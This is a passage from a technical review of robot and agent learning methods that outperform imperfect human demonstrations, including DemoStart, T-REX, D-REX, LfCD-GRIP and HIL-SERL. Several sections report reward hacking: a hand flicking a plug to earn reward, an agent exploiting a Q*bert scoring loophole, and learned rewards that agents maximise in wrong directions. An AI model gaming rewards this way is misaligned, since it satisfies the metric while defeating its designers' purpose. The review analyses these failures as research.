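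WHIRL chose the best variations by comparing video of the robot's attempts with video of the human demonstration. Software removed the person from one and the robot from the other, so that a drawer or door seemed to open by itself. A neural network trained to recognise actions then measured how similar the two videos were. The robot adjusted its policy towards the ten attempts that matched best. It also made some attempts designed to cause as much visible change in the scene as possible, so that it would not get stuck repeating the person's path.

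The robot's first attempts, which followed the path of the person's hand, succeeded about 43% of the time at opening and closing drawers and about 40% of the time with doors. Success later rose to about 83% for drawers and 92% for doors. When the team left the person and the robot in the videos, success reached only 47% for drawers and 53% for doors. The team thinks the network's selection then depended too much on who was moving, so it picked the wrong attempts.

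In Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Learn Household Tasks by Watching Humans*, a robot sometimes missed a refrigerator's handle completely on its first tries, but could open the door after a few hours of practice. According to the article, the robot did not need to copy the person's movements as long as the door ended up open. But its learning method, WHIRL, searched only near the person's path, and mainly helped the robot carry out the person's method more reliably. Later systems have mostly moved the practice into simulators, where a robot can make millions of attempts without damaging real objects.

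*X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) combined simulated practice with a reward that needs no information about the person's hand. The demonstrator is again a person on video, but the robot is an arm with a simple gripper, so the embodiment gap is wider than for the Allegro hand. The system reduces the object's path to a series of waypoints. It rewards the robot for bringing its gripper near the object, and then for moving the object towards the next waypoint. The target advances when the object reaches a waypoint, regardless of the video's timing, so the robot can work faster than the person, which Human2Sim2Robot's reward does not allow.

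The policy that practises in the simulator receives the exact position of every object. A real robot has only its cameras, so the researchers recorded 500 successful simulated runs of each task, rendered them as realistic images and trained a second policy to copy them. The policy that controls the real robot therefore imitates a trained program, which learned from a person's effect on the object.

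The team tested five tasks on the real robot, with ten trials of each, and measured how far the robot got through the stages of each task. X-Sim improved this progress by about 30% on average over methods that convert the person's hand movements into robot movements. Converting the movements also worked well in the kitchen tasks, where a gripper could do roughly what the person's hand did. It broke down in the tabletop tasks, where the arm could not physically follow the hand, so the freedom to use other movements helped most there.

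In a second comparison, the robot had to push a wooden letter into line with another. X-Sim averaged 83.3% progress and a version of Human2Sim2Robot averaged 43.3%. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to the robots' inputs, because X-Sim's policy used camera images while the other used estimates of the object's position, and small errors in those estimates hurt its performance. The gap therefore isn't evidence that using the person's hand pose is harmful.

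Dan and colleagues also compared X-Sim with cloning from teleoperation on a task of moving a mustard bottle. X-Sim reached a 90% success rate with one minute of human video, while cloning reached 70% with ten minutes of robot demonstrations. At the recording speeds they give, that is about three videos and ten demonstrations. These times do not include scanning the scene or training in the simulator. The X-Sim tests measure progress and success, and they do not describe a new grip as striking as the one on the plate.

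### Practice that starts in the middle

Human2Sim2Robot and X-Sim use a demonstration to define the reward, while *DemoStart* (Bauza, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations only to decide where practice begins. The Google DeepMind team worked with a robot arm and a three-fingered hand. People recorded the demonstrations by steering a simulated version of the robot with a 3D mouse and a keyboard. Recording 20 demonstrations of inserting a plug into a socket took half an hour.

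The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 for everything else. An untrained robot moving its fingers at random would almost never insert a plug, so it would have no reward to learn from. DemoStart therefore saves the complete state of the simulation at every step of each demonstration and lets the robot start an attempt from any saved state, for example with the plug already above the socket. Other researchers had earlier trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by starting it from points within a single recorded demonstration.

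The choice of starting points was essential. The program tries the current policy four times from the task's normal starting position, then from each of eight points spread along a demonstration, from early to late. If all four attempts fail, it moves on to a later and usually easier point. If some succeed and some fail, it runs 50 practice attempts from that point, because there the policy can learn which actions lead to success. If all four succeed, it picks a new set of points. At first the robot practises only the last moments of the task, and its starting points move back towards the beginning as it improves.

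With ordinary starting positions and the same reward, a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning never inserted the plug. Starting from random points in the demonstrations did not help either. Adding the rule about mixed success and failure raised the success rate in simulation to 97.2%, and the complete method, which also favours earlier starting points, reached 99.6%. Starting earlier also means the robot can learn to grasp the plug for itself and develop its own grip. People steering a robot hand by mouse often end up with awkward grips, and a robot that always started from those grips would spend its practice learning to recover from them.

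Twelve of the 20 plug demonstrations showed a person inserting a plug that started upright. The other eight showed a person flipping a fallen plug upright without inserting it. The trained policy sometimes grasped the plug while it lay on its side, turned it in the air and pushed it into the socket. None of the insertion demonstrations contained this method. The obvious way to combine the two kinds of demonstration would have been to stand the plug up before grasping and inserting it, but the reward was no higher for doing so, and training did not use the demonstrators' actions.

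The agent discovered a method that was absent from its demonstrations, but people could think of it too. In a separate comparison, six people operated the real robot with a sensor glove. Some of them also turned the plug in the hand, while others lifted it and dropped it to change its orientation.

The agents were also much faster than their demonstrators. In simulation, they took a median of 3.5 seconds to put a screwdriver in a cup, while the demonstrations took a median of 93.2 seconds. Much of this difference is probably because the demonstrators steered the robot hand with a mouse and keyboard, which is more awkward than using their own hands.

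On the real robot, the results were more mixed. As with X-Sim, the team cloned a camera-based policy from the one trained in simulation. They gave it 100 attempts at each task:

| Task | Trained policy in simulation | Camera-based policy on the real robot | Policy cloned from people operating the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the plug | 99.7% | 97% | 64% |
| Insert the plug | 99.6% | 64% | 2% |
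| Turn a cube to a chosen side | 99.9% | 97% | not tested |

The policy in the last column learned from more than 2,000 successful demonstrations of each plug task. Bauza and colleagues think it did badly partly because the operators had different styles and often paused, whereas the program trained in simulation gave smoother and more consistent demonstrations. The operators did better than any of the policies at inserting the real plug, which was the most delicate task. They succeeded about three times in four with a limit of 50 seconds, while the camera-based policy had three minutes and succeeded 64% of the time. In simulation, though, DemoStart was faster than its demonstrators.

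The agent also learned to flick the plug into the air, because at first it earned a reward as soon as the plug was 5 cm above the surface. The researchers wanted a stable lift, so they changed the reward to require holding the plug up for half a second. Flicking the plug and turning it in the air both came from the freedom to use any method that earned the reward. The researchers kept the turning and removed the flicking because they could see that only the turning met the purpose of the task. Bauza and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to give guarantees about policies that do not follow the demonstrations closely.

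### How much of the demonstration to keep

In the two years since DemoStart, projects have tried keeping both less and more of the demonstration. *Dex-One2Many* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps very little. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, extracts a list of relations and their order from one video of a person. For sweeping a toy cat into a dustpan, the hand must hold the brush, the brush must touch the toy, and the toy must end up inside the dustpan. The list leaves open the object's exact path, the grip and the starting layout. The program generates many starting situations for each stage, and the reward measures progress towards the next relation.

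On a real robot hand, this method succeeded in 75% of trials with layouts that differed from the video. Two other methods from 2026, which stay closer to the person's hand movements or the object's path, succeeded in at most 15%. When the layout matched the video, the new method led by only 6.5 percentage points. Following the recorded path thus works well only while the objects stay where they were in the video.

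Lee and colleagues also trained four combinations of arm and hand in simulation, with average success rates between 94.6% and 96.8%. Different hands learned different types of grip for the same task, and a single hand changed its grip when the object lay differently. The video and task description were the same for all four combinations, so the differences between hands support the idea that a robot's body is a source of new methods.

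Leaving so much unspecified made learning harder. On the sweeping task, success fell from over 90% to about 16% when the researchers removed the generated starting situations, and to zero when they removed the reward for progress. They also needed 49,152 simulated copies of the robot practising at once. With half as many copies, success stayed below 25% after the same number of training updates.

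Other groups have returned to following the demonstration more closely. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, compare the forces and twists that the person's and the robot's contacts could apply to the object. The robot can use different fingers in different places if the mechanical effect is similar, but it loses reward for touching a part of the object that the person was not touching at that moment, and for missing a contact that the person made. It also earns some reward for staying near the person's hand movements, as converted for the robot hand.

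On 60 simulated tasks, this approach scored 92.6% and 89.4% on two measures of success, compared with 68.6% and 56.9% for Human2Sim2Robot. The aim was to move the objects as the person had, so the comparison favours methods that follow a demonstration closely. The same approach was one of the two that did badly when Lee and colleagues changed the layout.

*HandMimicX* (2026) criticizes object-based rewards for neglecting whether the robot's grip looks natural, and adds the person's hand pose at first contact as a constraint. A humanlike grip may be easier for bystanders to predict, but this constraint would discourage grips like the one that worked for the plate.

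If a robot is humanlike enough, developers can have it copy most of a person's movement. In *ATLAS* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot follows the whole-body motion from one human video, with its reach adjusted to the new object's position. By practising, the robot learns to correct small errors in where its hand ends up, which raised its success at picking objects off the floor from 25% to 63%. The robot got better at carrying out the person's method, but it had little freedom to find another.

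## Working out the goal behind imperfect demonstrations

The robot hands practised using a reward that researchers had written. An agent without a written reward can still outperform its demonstrator by working out the demonstrator's goal and pursuing it more effectively. This is difficult because the agent has to infer what excellent behaviour would look like from mediocre examples.

### From matching an expert to beating one

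Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as a car's speed or its distance from the car in front:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The agent knows the features φ but not the weights w. Let μ(π) be the list of feature totals that a policy π collects on average, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), the sum of each total times its weight. If the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's totals add up to at most ε, their expected rewards differ by at most ε for any weights between −1 and 1.

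The agent therefore doesn't need to find the true weights. It guesses weights that give the expert the largest lead over every policy found so far, finds the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the lead is small. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes few rounds and produces a policy about as good as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not the number of possible situations.

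The bound works in both directions, so a learner that matches the expert's totals cannot do much better than the expert either. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by assuming that the agent also knows whether each feature is good or bad. If "collisions" becomes "collisions avoided", every feature is good and no weight is negative. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over the expert:

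v* = max over π of [ min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ(expert)) ]

The least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert, so the learner's guaranteed lead is its smallest lead on any one feature. Suppose an expert driver scores 6 for speed and 7 for safety. A policy that scores 8 and 8 is better by at least 1 under any weights. A policy that scores 10 and 5 could be anywhere from 4 better to 2 worse, depending on the weights, so the learner prefers the first policy. The value of v* is never negative, because copying the expert gives a lead of zero. It is positive if some policy, or random mixture of policies, beats the expert on every feature.

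Suppose the features in the fictional box example are speed, drops avoided and an unscratched table. Sliding the box is worse for the table than lifting it, so this learning method would give the agent no reason to slide. If nobody had listed the table's condition as a feature, the agent would slide the box, and the guarantee would cover only speed and drops.

### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that Syed and Schapire's method needs hand-made features and has to solve a complete planning problem many times. Their method, T-REX, replaces the hand-made features with a neural network and the known signs with a ranking. It learns from recordings sorted from worst to best, which don't include the demonstrator's actions.

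The network assigns a reward r(s) to every situation. If recording j ranks above recording i, training should give j the higher total. The method treats the probability that j is better as

P(j better than i) = exp(Σ r(s) over j) / [exp(Σ r(s) over i) + exp(Σ r(s) over j)]

This has the same form as the noisily rational model of people, with two recordings as the options. The loss is the sum of −log P over all the ranked pairs. To get more training examples from a few recordings, the program compares short clips and counts a clip from a better recording as the better one. Once the network has learned a reward, an agent learns to increase it through ordinary reinforcement learning.

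For example, suppose three recordings show a robot walking 1, 2 and 3 metres in the same time, ranked from worst to best, and the learned reward is w per metre. With w = 2, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the 3-metre walk is better than the 2-metre walk, and 0.98 that it is better than the 1-metre walk. Both probabilities rise with w, so training increases w. A 10-metre walk would then earn 10w, compared with 3w for the best demonstration, so the agent can earn more reward by walking farther than any demonstration showed.

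Older inverse reinforcement learning methods usually infer a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, such as a reward for walking at the demonstrators' average speed. A ranking that puts the fastest walk first rules out that reward, which would not score that walk highest. The ranking is still consistent with a reward that rises with distance up to 3 metres and then falls, so the network's output beyond the best demonstration is a guess that the trend continues.

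Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. The demonstrators were programs at various stages of training, and the researchers ranked their recordings by true game score. With 12 recordings per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, where it scored zero. It more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four games, including Breakout, where it averaged 221 points compared with 32.

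They also used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by their true scores:

| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX average |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

Both failures were in games that, like Hero, require finding a way through mazes while balancing several aims. All the T-REX averages come from the best of three training runs, and someone without access to the score could not have picked the best run this way.

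Agents sometimes beat the demonstrator without using a new method. In one test, a simulated two-legged runner learned from recordings of a barely trained program that crawled. The runner also crawled, but it covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration. An agent trained on the true reward reached 199.

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid pursued by a snake. The agent learned to score repeatedly by luring the snake off the edge, which none of the programs had done in their demonstrations. It averaged 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best of them. However, the reward it learned from the ranking predicted true scores poorly in this game, so luck probably played a part.

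### Rankings made from noise

Sorting recordings takes effort, and people make mistakes. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, therefore generate the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Clone a policy from a few unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own choice otherwise.
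3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking as in T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

The method assumes that the clone plays clearly better than random and gets worse as the noise increases. If so, anything common in the clean runs but rare in the noisy ones is probably good, and anything equally common at all noise levels probably doesn't matter. For each Atari game, the team used ten demonstrations from a partly trained program and generated 100 runs across five noise levels.

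D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, failing only at the table-tennis game Pong. On two simulated robots, it outperformed the best demonstration by 77% and 418%. Its average gain on Atari games was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Using the loophole earns a very high score, but a person who wanted to see the game played well might not consider it good play.

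Brown and colleagues also prove when a learner of this kind is certain to beat its demonstrator. For a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, it is enough that

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > e_Φ + 2e_R / (1 − γ)

J is the expected total of the true reward. The number e_R is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. The term e_Φ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the best policy and those of the learner. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per situation, the term containing e_R and γ equals 2. The demonstrator then has to fall short of the best possible result by more than 2 + e_Φ.

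The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the demonstrator performs poorly. Nobody can measure a neural network's largest error over every possible situation, so the theorem is more useful for explaining how such learners succeed than for guaranteeing that any particular one will.

Noise reveals careless mistakes more easily than consistent ones. Suppose D-REX learned from the person who always pushed a tool into the useless top hole of the puzzle box. The clone would copy this step and the noisier runs would include it less often, so the learned reward would probably treat it as valuable. A human ranking of the same recordings could not show whether the step was useful, because every recording would include it.

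### Demonstrators held back by their controls

D-REX and T-REX treat the demonstrator as a poor player. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considers people who know how to do the task but have clumsy controls. Its demonstrators used a game controller to steer a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The controller moved the arm along only one axis at a time, so the recordings show slow, separate movements left, forward and down. The robot can move along all three axes at once.

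Their system, LfCD-GRIP, is based on the idea that a recording shows progress towards a goal. A neural network learns to give each recorded situation a *proximity* of δⁿ, where n is the number of steps left in the recording and δ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95. The goal has a proximity of 1, and a situation ten steps earlier has a proximity of about 0.60. The agent's reward for each step is the increase in proximity, which is calculated without using the demonstrator's actions.

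An earlier version of this idea set the proximity of every situation the agent reached by itself towards zero. This made training stable but discouraged shortcuts, which pass through situations that the demonstrators never visited. LfCD-GRIP fills in the missing values as follows:

1. It makes several predictions for a situation with random parts of the network switched off. If the predictions vary no more than they do for the recorded situations, the situation counts as familiar.
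2. It looks for stretches of the agent's own attempts that begin and end in familiar situations.
3. It assigns gradually changing proximities to the situations in between. All other unfamiliar situations still get zero.

Suppose the agent leaves the demonstrated route 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it two moves later, 10 steps from the goal. The proximities at these two points are 0.36 and 0.60, and the unfamiliar situation between them gets the value for 15 steps, about 0.46. The agent receives the same total reward in two moves as it would in ten on the demonstrated route. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, so the shortcut is worth more.

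Early in training, the program randomly replaces most of the filled-in values with zero, then gradually stops. Without this precaution, the agent relied on poor early estimates and failed a simulated grasping task.

On the real robot, the new policy picked up the cube in 12 seconds, while a policy cloned from the same people's demonstrations took 100. The new policy was therefore about eight times as fast, although Li and colleagues say ten. The cloned policy inherited the controller's limits, so the difference shows how much those limits slowed it more than it shows that the new policy is better than a person's own hand. The task was also simple, since the gripper always pointed down and the cube started in one of three places.

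Two simulated tests with planning programs as demonstrators help show what the filled-in values contribute. On a grid, a demonstrator that could not move diagonally needed 32 steps. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2, close to the optimum of 24, and no other method beat the demonstrator. In a maze, a demonstrator that could only accelerate gently needed 264 steps, while LfCD-GRIP needed 103. But the earlier proximity method needed 113, so most of the gain in the maze came from rewarding progress instead of copying actions.

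An agent trained this way on the ten lifts in the fictional box example might well learn to slide the box instead. The agent has seen the box at rest at both its starting point and its destination, and the method would fill in the values between them. The method assumes that any detour in the recordings is due to the demonstrator's limits. If the people had lifted the box to protect the table, the agent would discard that precaution along with the slowness, unless it could observe scratches.

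### Curiosity in place of a goal

In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded a trained program playing each of six Atari games until it lost its first life, then gave their agent only a tenth of each recording to learn from. Their system, ILDE, adds up three rewards.

The first reward is for imitation. A second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the agent receives more reward when its behaviour looks like the demonstrator's.

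The other two encourage exploration. For the curiosity bonus, a network first learns from the recording to predict what happens next. The agent then earns a bonus wherever this prediction is wrong, which tends to happen in parts of the game that the recording did not cover. The variety bonus is log(1 + d), where d is the distance from each situation to one of the nearest situations in the agent's recent play, measured on a compressed description of the screen. This bonus is larger when the agent spreads out than when it keeps returning to similar situations.

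ILDE's average score was 5.33 times the demonstrator's, ranging from 1.13 times in StarGunner to 11.3 times in Q*bert. Scores varied widely between runs. In StarGunner, the standard deviation over ten runs was about 38,600 points, larger than the average score of 25,400.

Training with some of the rewards removed shows where the improvement came from:

| Rewards used | Average multiple of the demonstrator's score | Games in which the agent did better |
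|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and variety | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity and variety | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

An agent with no reward for imitation still scored nearly five times as much as the demonstrator. It used the recording mainly to identify what was no longer new. Curiosity works well in these games because a player who survives and reaches new parts of the game usually scores more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend partly on this match between novelty and score. In the fictional box example, a curious agent might prefer tipping the box over to delivering it. On four simulated robot tasks, ILDE's lead over curiosity alone was mostly smaller, and on one task ILDE scored 998 to curiosity's 997. ILDE's results are therefore weak evidence that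 an agent can infer a demonstrator's goal.

The agent in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) also beats its demonstrators, but it receives the game's real reward and does not have to infer a goal. It fills in the actions missing from the recordings, then gives more weight to the demonstrator's choice or its own, depending on which it expects to score more. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, the agent scored 186, while its demonstrators, which were partly trained programs, scored 95. The demonstrators' influence was greatest in the middle of training and had almost disappeared by the end.

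### Rewards that follow the wrong thing

The main danger in inferring a goal is that the agent mistakes something that merely accompanies success for the goal itself. Suppose the three walks of 1, 2 and 3 metres took 2, 4 and 6 steps. A reward for the number of steps explains the ranking as well as a reward for distance, but an agent could earn it by marching on the spot.

In theory, comparisons eliminate wrong rewards quickly. Brown and colleagues calculate that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, seven random comparisons are enough to exclude 99% of the possible weightings. But they note that such random comparisons are not available in practice. If steps and distance rise together in every recording, comparing those recordings cannot show which of the two is the goal. Adding one recording of a robot that takes many steps but gets nowhere, and ranking it last, would rule out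 steps.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the same problem in cloned policies. Its example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the light can predict the recorded braking very well by braking whenever the light is on. When the clone drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and may drive better despite having less information.

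The team reproduced this in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the policy observed. To fix it, they trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs. They then found the right subset either by asking an expert about a few situations or by trying the candidates and comparing their rewards. Both methods use information that the recordings do not contain.

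A learned reward can make the problem worse, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever the reward overvalues. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons in several simulated tasks. Some of these rewards predicted new comparisons almost perfectly but led to bad behaviour when an agent was trained to maximise them. The agent moved into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, mistaken comparisons and missing information about the situation could all make this worse. A good score on held-out comparisons is not enough to show that a learned reward is safe to maximise.

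In the T-REX experiments, for example, the reward learned for Pong favoured long games over winning ones. The researchers also hid the score and the number of lives left on the screen, because the network might otherwise have learned just to read the score. In some games they had to hide other displays, such as the car's race position in Enduro. Such precautions work only for misleading clues that people think of in advance.

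Online workers judged pairs of recordings, and their majority answers agreed with the true scores for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games when trained on these answers. In Enduro, where agreement was lowest, its average score fell from 587 with correct rankings to almost zero.

Brown and colleagues tested whether D-REX had merely learned to reward survival, since players who do well also tend to survive longer. They trained another agent with only a bonus for staying alive, and D-REX did better in every Atari game except Pong. This comparison rules out survival as the learned goal, but it does not test other false goals.

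### Recent safeguards

Some of the systems from 2025 and 2026 limit the damage a wrong reward can do. LfCD-GRIP, for example, gives no credit for an excursion into unfamiliar situations unless the agent returns to a familiar one. This makes it harder for the agent to collect reward where the network's estimates are uncertain. It offers less protection against a misleading clue present throughout the demonstrations, because the network's uncertainty about that clue would be low.

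Another approach is to learn from many more recordings. Li and colleagues mention two recent systems, ReWiND (2025) and Robometer (2026), that estimate a robot's progress using large robot datasets or pretrained vision-language models. More varied recordings should remove some accidental connections, such as the one between steps and distance, but not those that hold across the whole dataset.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human judgement. Given recordings from several demonstrators of unknown skill, a network learns to guess who produced each action. The method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour in different proportions, so the differences between them show which actions belong together. From this, it estimates how good each action is and uses the estimate as a reward.

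These estimates can get good and bad actions backwards, because the recordings may separate the actions into two groups without showing which group is good. The agent could then learn to pursue the mistakes. To prevent this, an expert checks the labels of five recorded actions, and the program reverses all the labels if most of the five are wrong. In further tests, checking a single action worked about as well.

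The team created six artificial demonstrators for these experiments by mixing actions from a fully trained program and a partly trained one. In the harder test, only about 10% of the actions came from the fully trained program. On a simulated four-legged robot, the new method scored 5,932. The demonstrations averaged 1,816, and the other methods that used the same mixed data scored at most 1,473. A standard imitation method that received only the good actions scored 5,542 and did better than the new method on the three other robots.

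The method thus recovered the best behaviour in a poor dataset, which is less ambitious than finding behaviour better than anything the demonstrators did. The expert's answers also correct only one kind of error, reversed labels. If one person in a real dataset is left-handed and another right-handed, the method may treat this difference in style as a difference in skill, and reversing the labels would not help.

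## Robot arms that became faster than their teachers

A robot arm that learns from teleoperation copies the person's slowness along with the movements. With practice, the arm can become faster by carrying out the same method more quickly or by switching to a different one. In the fictional box example, an arm that learned to lift the box in 3 seconds instead of 4 would still be using the people's method, while an arm that slid the box would be using a different one. Most of the speed gains researchers have measured on real robot arms come from carrying out the demonstrated method more quickly.

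### Pauses before difficult movements

People often pause before a difficult movement, such as grasping a glass. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied what policies learn from such pauses. People steered a pair of simulated robot arms through nine tasks, recording 214 to 616 demonstrations of each. Policies trained to copy these demonstrations often stalled at a difficult point, barely moving. This idling occurred in 84.9% of the failed attempts.

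Near the glass, many of the recorded actions are tiny movements, so the policy predicts one tiny movement after another. The team's measurements support this explanation, since the policy's predicted actions varied only about a sixth as much during idling as at other times. This means it was repeating one ineffective action rather than switching between several.

To reduce idling, the team deleted the tiny movements from the recordings and had the robot move for longer between observations. Idling then occurred in only 3.5% of failures, but the policy often did worse overall, probably because tiny movements are also the precise ones. The team got better results when they left the recordings unchanged, detected when the robot was idling and moved its arms slightly back towards their starting position. This raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points in simulation.

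The same trick raised success by 15 to 35 points on a real three-fingered hand inserting a connector. The hand's policy had learned from a program trained with DemoStart, not from people, and the program's runs contained no pauses, so copied pauses are only one cause of idling. Chen and colleagues attribute the hand's idling to differences between the simulator and the real world.

Developers can also speed up the demonstrated movement directly. *AI system helps robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times faster* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes SAIL, a Georgia Tech system that lets robots perform tasks faster than the people who demonstrated them, without retraining for each speed. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) changes the recordings before training. A language model sets how much to speed up each part of a recording, allowing more time where the robot has to line things up precisely.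 Both systems make the robot faster but keep the demonstrator's method.

### Practice with a person ready to take over

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, let real robot arms find their own speed. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains a separate policy for each task:

1. A person steers the robot with a 3D mouse, producing examples of success and failure. The researchers use the camera images to train a success detector, a neural network that judges whether the task is complete. It is usually right more than 95% of the time.
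2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. It earns a reward when the detector reports success and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using its gripper in some tasks.
4. If the robot gets stuck or is about to fail, the person takes over briefly and then hands back control.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy throughout. Half of the data for each update comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the practice attempts.

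The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. The tasks included installing computer parts, assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt with two arms and flipping an object in a pan. The team compared HIL-SERL with cloned policies, running 100 trials of each task:

| Task | Hours of training | Success: cloned | Success: HIL-SERL | Time: cloned | Time: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
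| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit part of a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average of all tasks | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

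For most tasks, the researchers trained the cloned policies with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over while the robot is running. They gave HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL the same number of practice attempts and aimed for a similar number of corrections. HG-DAgger cloned the person's actions, while HIL-SERL used them in reinforcement learning.

During training, HG-DAgger's task times did not improve and its success rate fluctuated. HIL-SERL's times fell, and it eventually needed no corrections. The human data alone therefore cannot explain the gain in speed.

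Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to discounting later rewards. In the memory card task, the robot chooses an action ten times a second, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.97. At the start of an attempt, a success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.97⁸³, or about 0.08, and a success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸, or about 0.23. Finishing 3.5 seconds sooner therefore nearly triples the value of the attempt, which gives the robot an incentive to work faster that behaviour cloning does not provide, even though nobody wrote a reward for speed.

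Corrections were impractical in the object-flipping task, so the researchers instead trained a policy by cloning 200 demonstrations. It did no better than a policy cloned from 20, with success rates of 46% and 47%.

Luo and colleagues call HIL-SERL's task times superhuman, but the table compares them with the times of cloned policies, which learned from people controlling the robot with a 3D mouse. A person could probably push in a memory card by hand in less than 4.8 seconds.

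### New movements or better practised ones

Some of HIL-SERL's movements look like inventions, though people may have shown them to the robot. When the dashboard part jammed, the robot quickly lifted both arms to free it, then approached again. When it had a poor grip on the USB plug, it let go and picked the plug up again. Luo and colleagues say that the robot acquired such reactions through practice, but not that people had never shown them. A person taking over from a stuck robot might well free a jammed part.

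Other evidence suggests the robot mostly refined the demonstrated method. The researchers mapped where the robot's hand went as it learned to insert the memory card. As training continued, its paths concentrated in a funnel around the demonstrations and corrections, narrowing towards the slot. The robot learned to return to a good path from many directions and follow it quickly.

The human examples were also essential. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL failed every trial of the three tasks used for this test. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in every trial of object flipping, 48% of trials with the memory card and none with the dashboard. But the robot also needed freedom to depart from the demonstrations, since a method that kept its actions close to them throughout training averaged only 33% success on the same three tasks.

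*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* describes a robot system that keeps a policy cloned from human demonstrations and trains a second policy through practice. At each step, both policies suggest an action, and the system carries out the one it estimates will lead to more reward. The researchers could therefore see which parts of a task the robot had copied. When fitting a pipe, the robot typically used the cloned policy to pick the pipe up and roughly align it, then the practised policy for the tight insertion. After one to two hours of practice, its success rate was up to 3.75 times that of cloning alone.

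On a simulated door-opening task, another reinforcement learning system outperformed that team's. Videos showed that the other system moved in ways that would be infeasible on a real robot, while the team's policy stayed closer to the human demonstrations.

### Asking for the better kind of action

HIL-SERL starts from scratch on each task. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence instead improved a large general-purpose policy that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

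Their training method, RECAP, relies on a second network, the *value function*, which estimates how well an attempt is going. Each step costs 1 point, success costs nothing more, and failure costs a large penalty. If an attempt is sure to succeed, its value is therefore minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than the value function expected:

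A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

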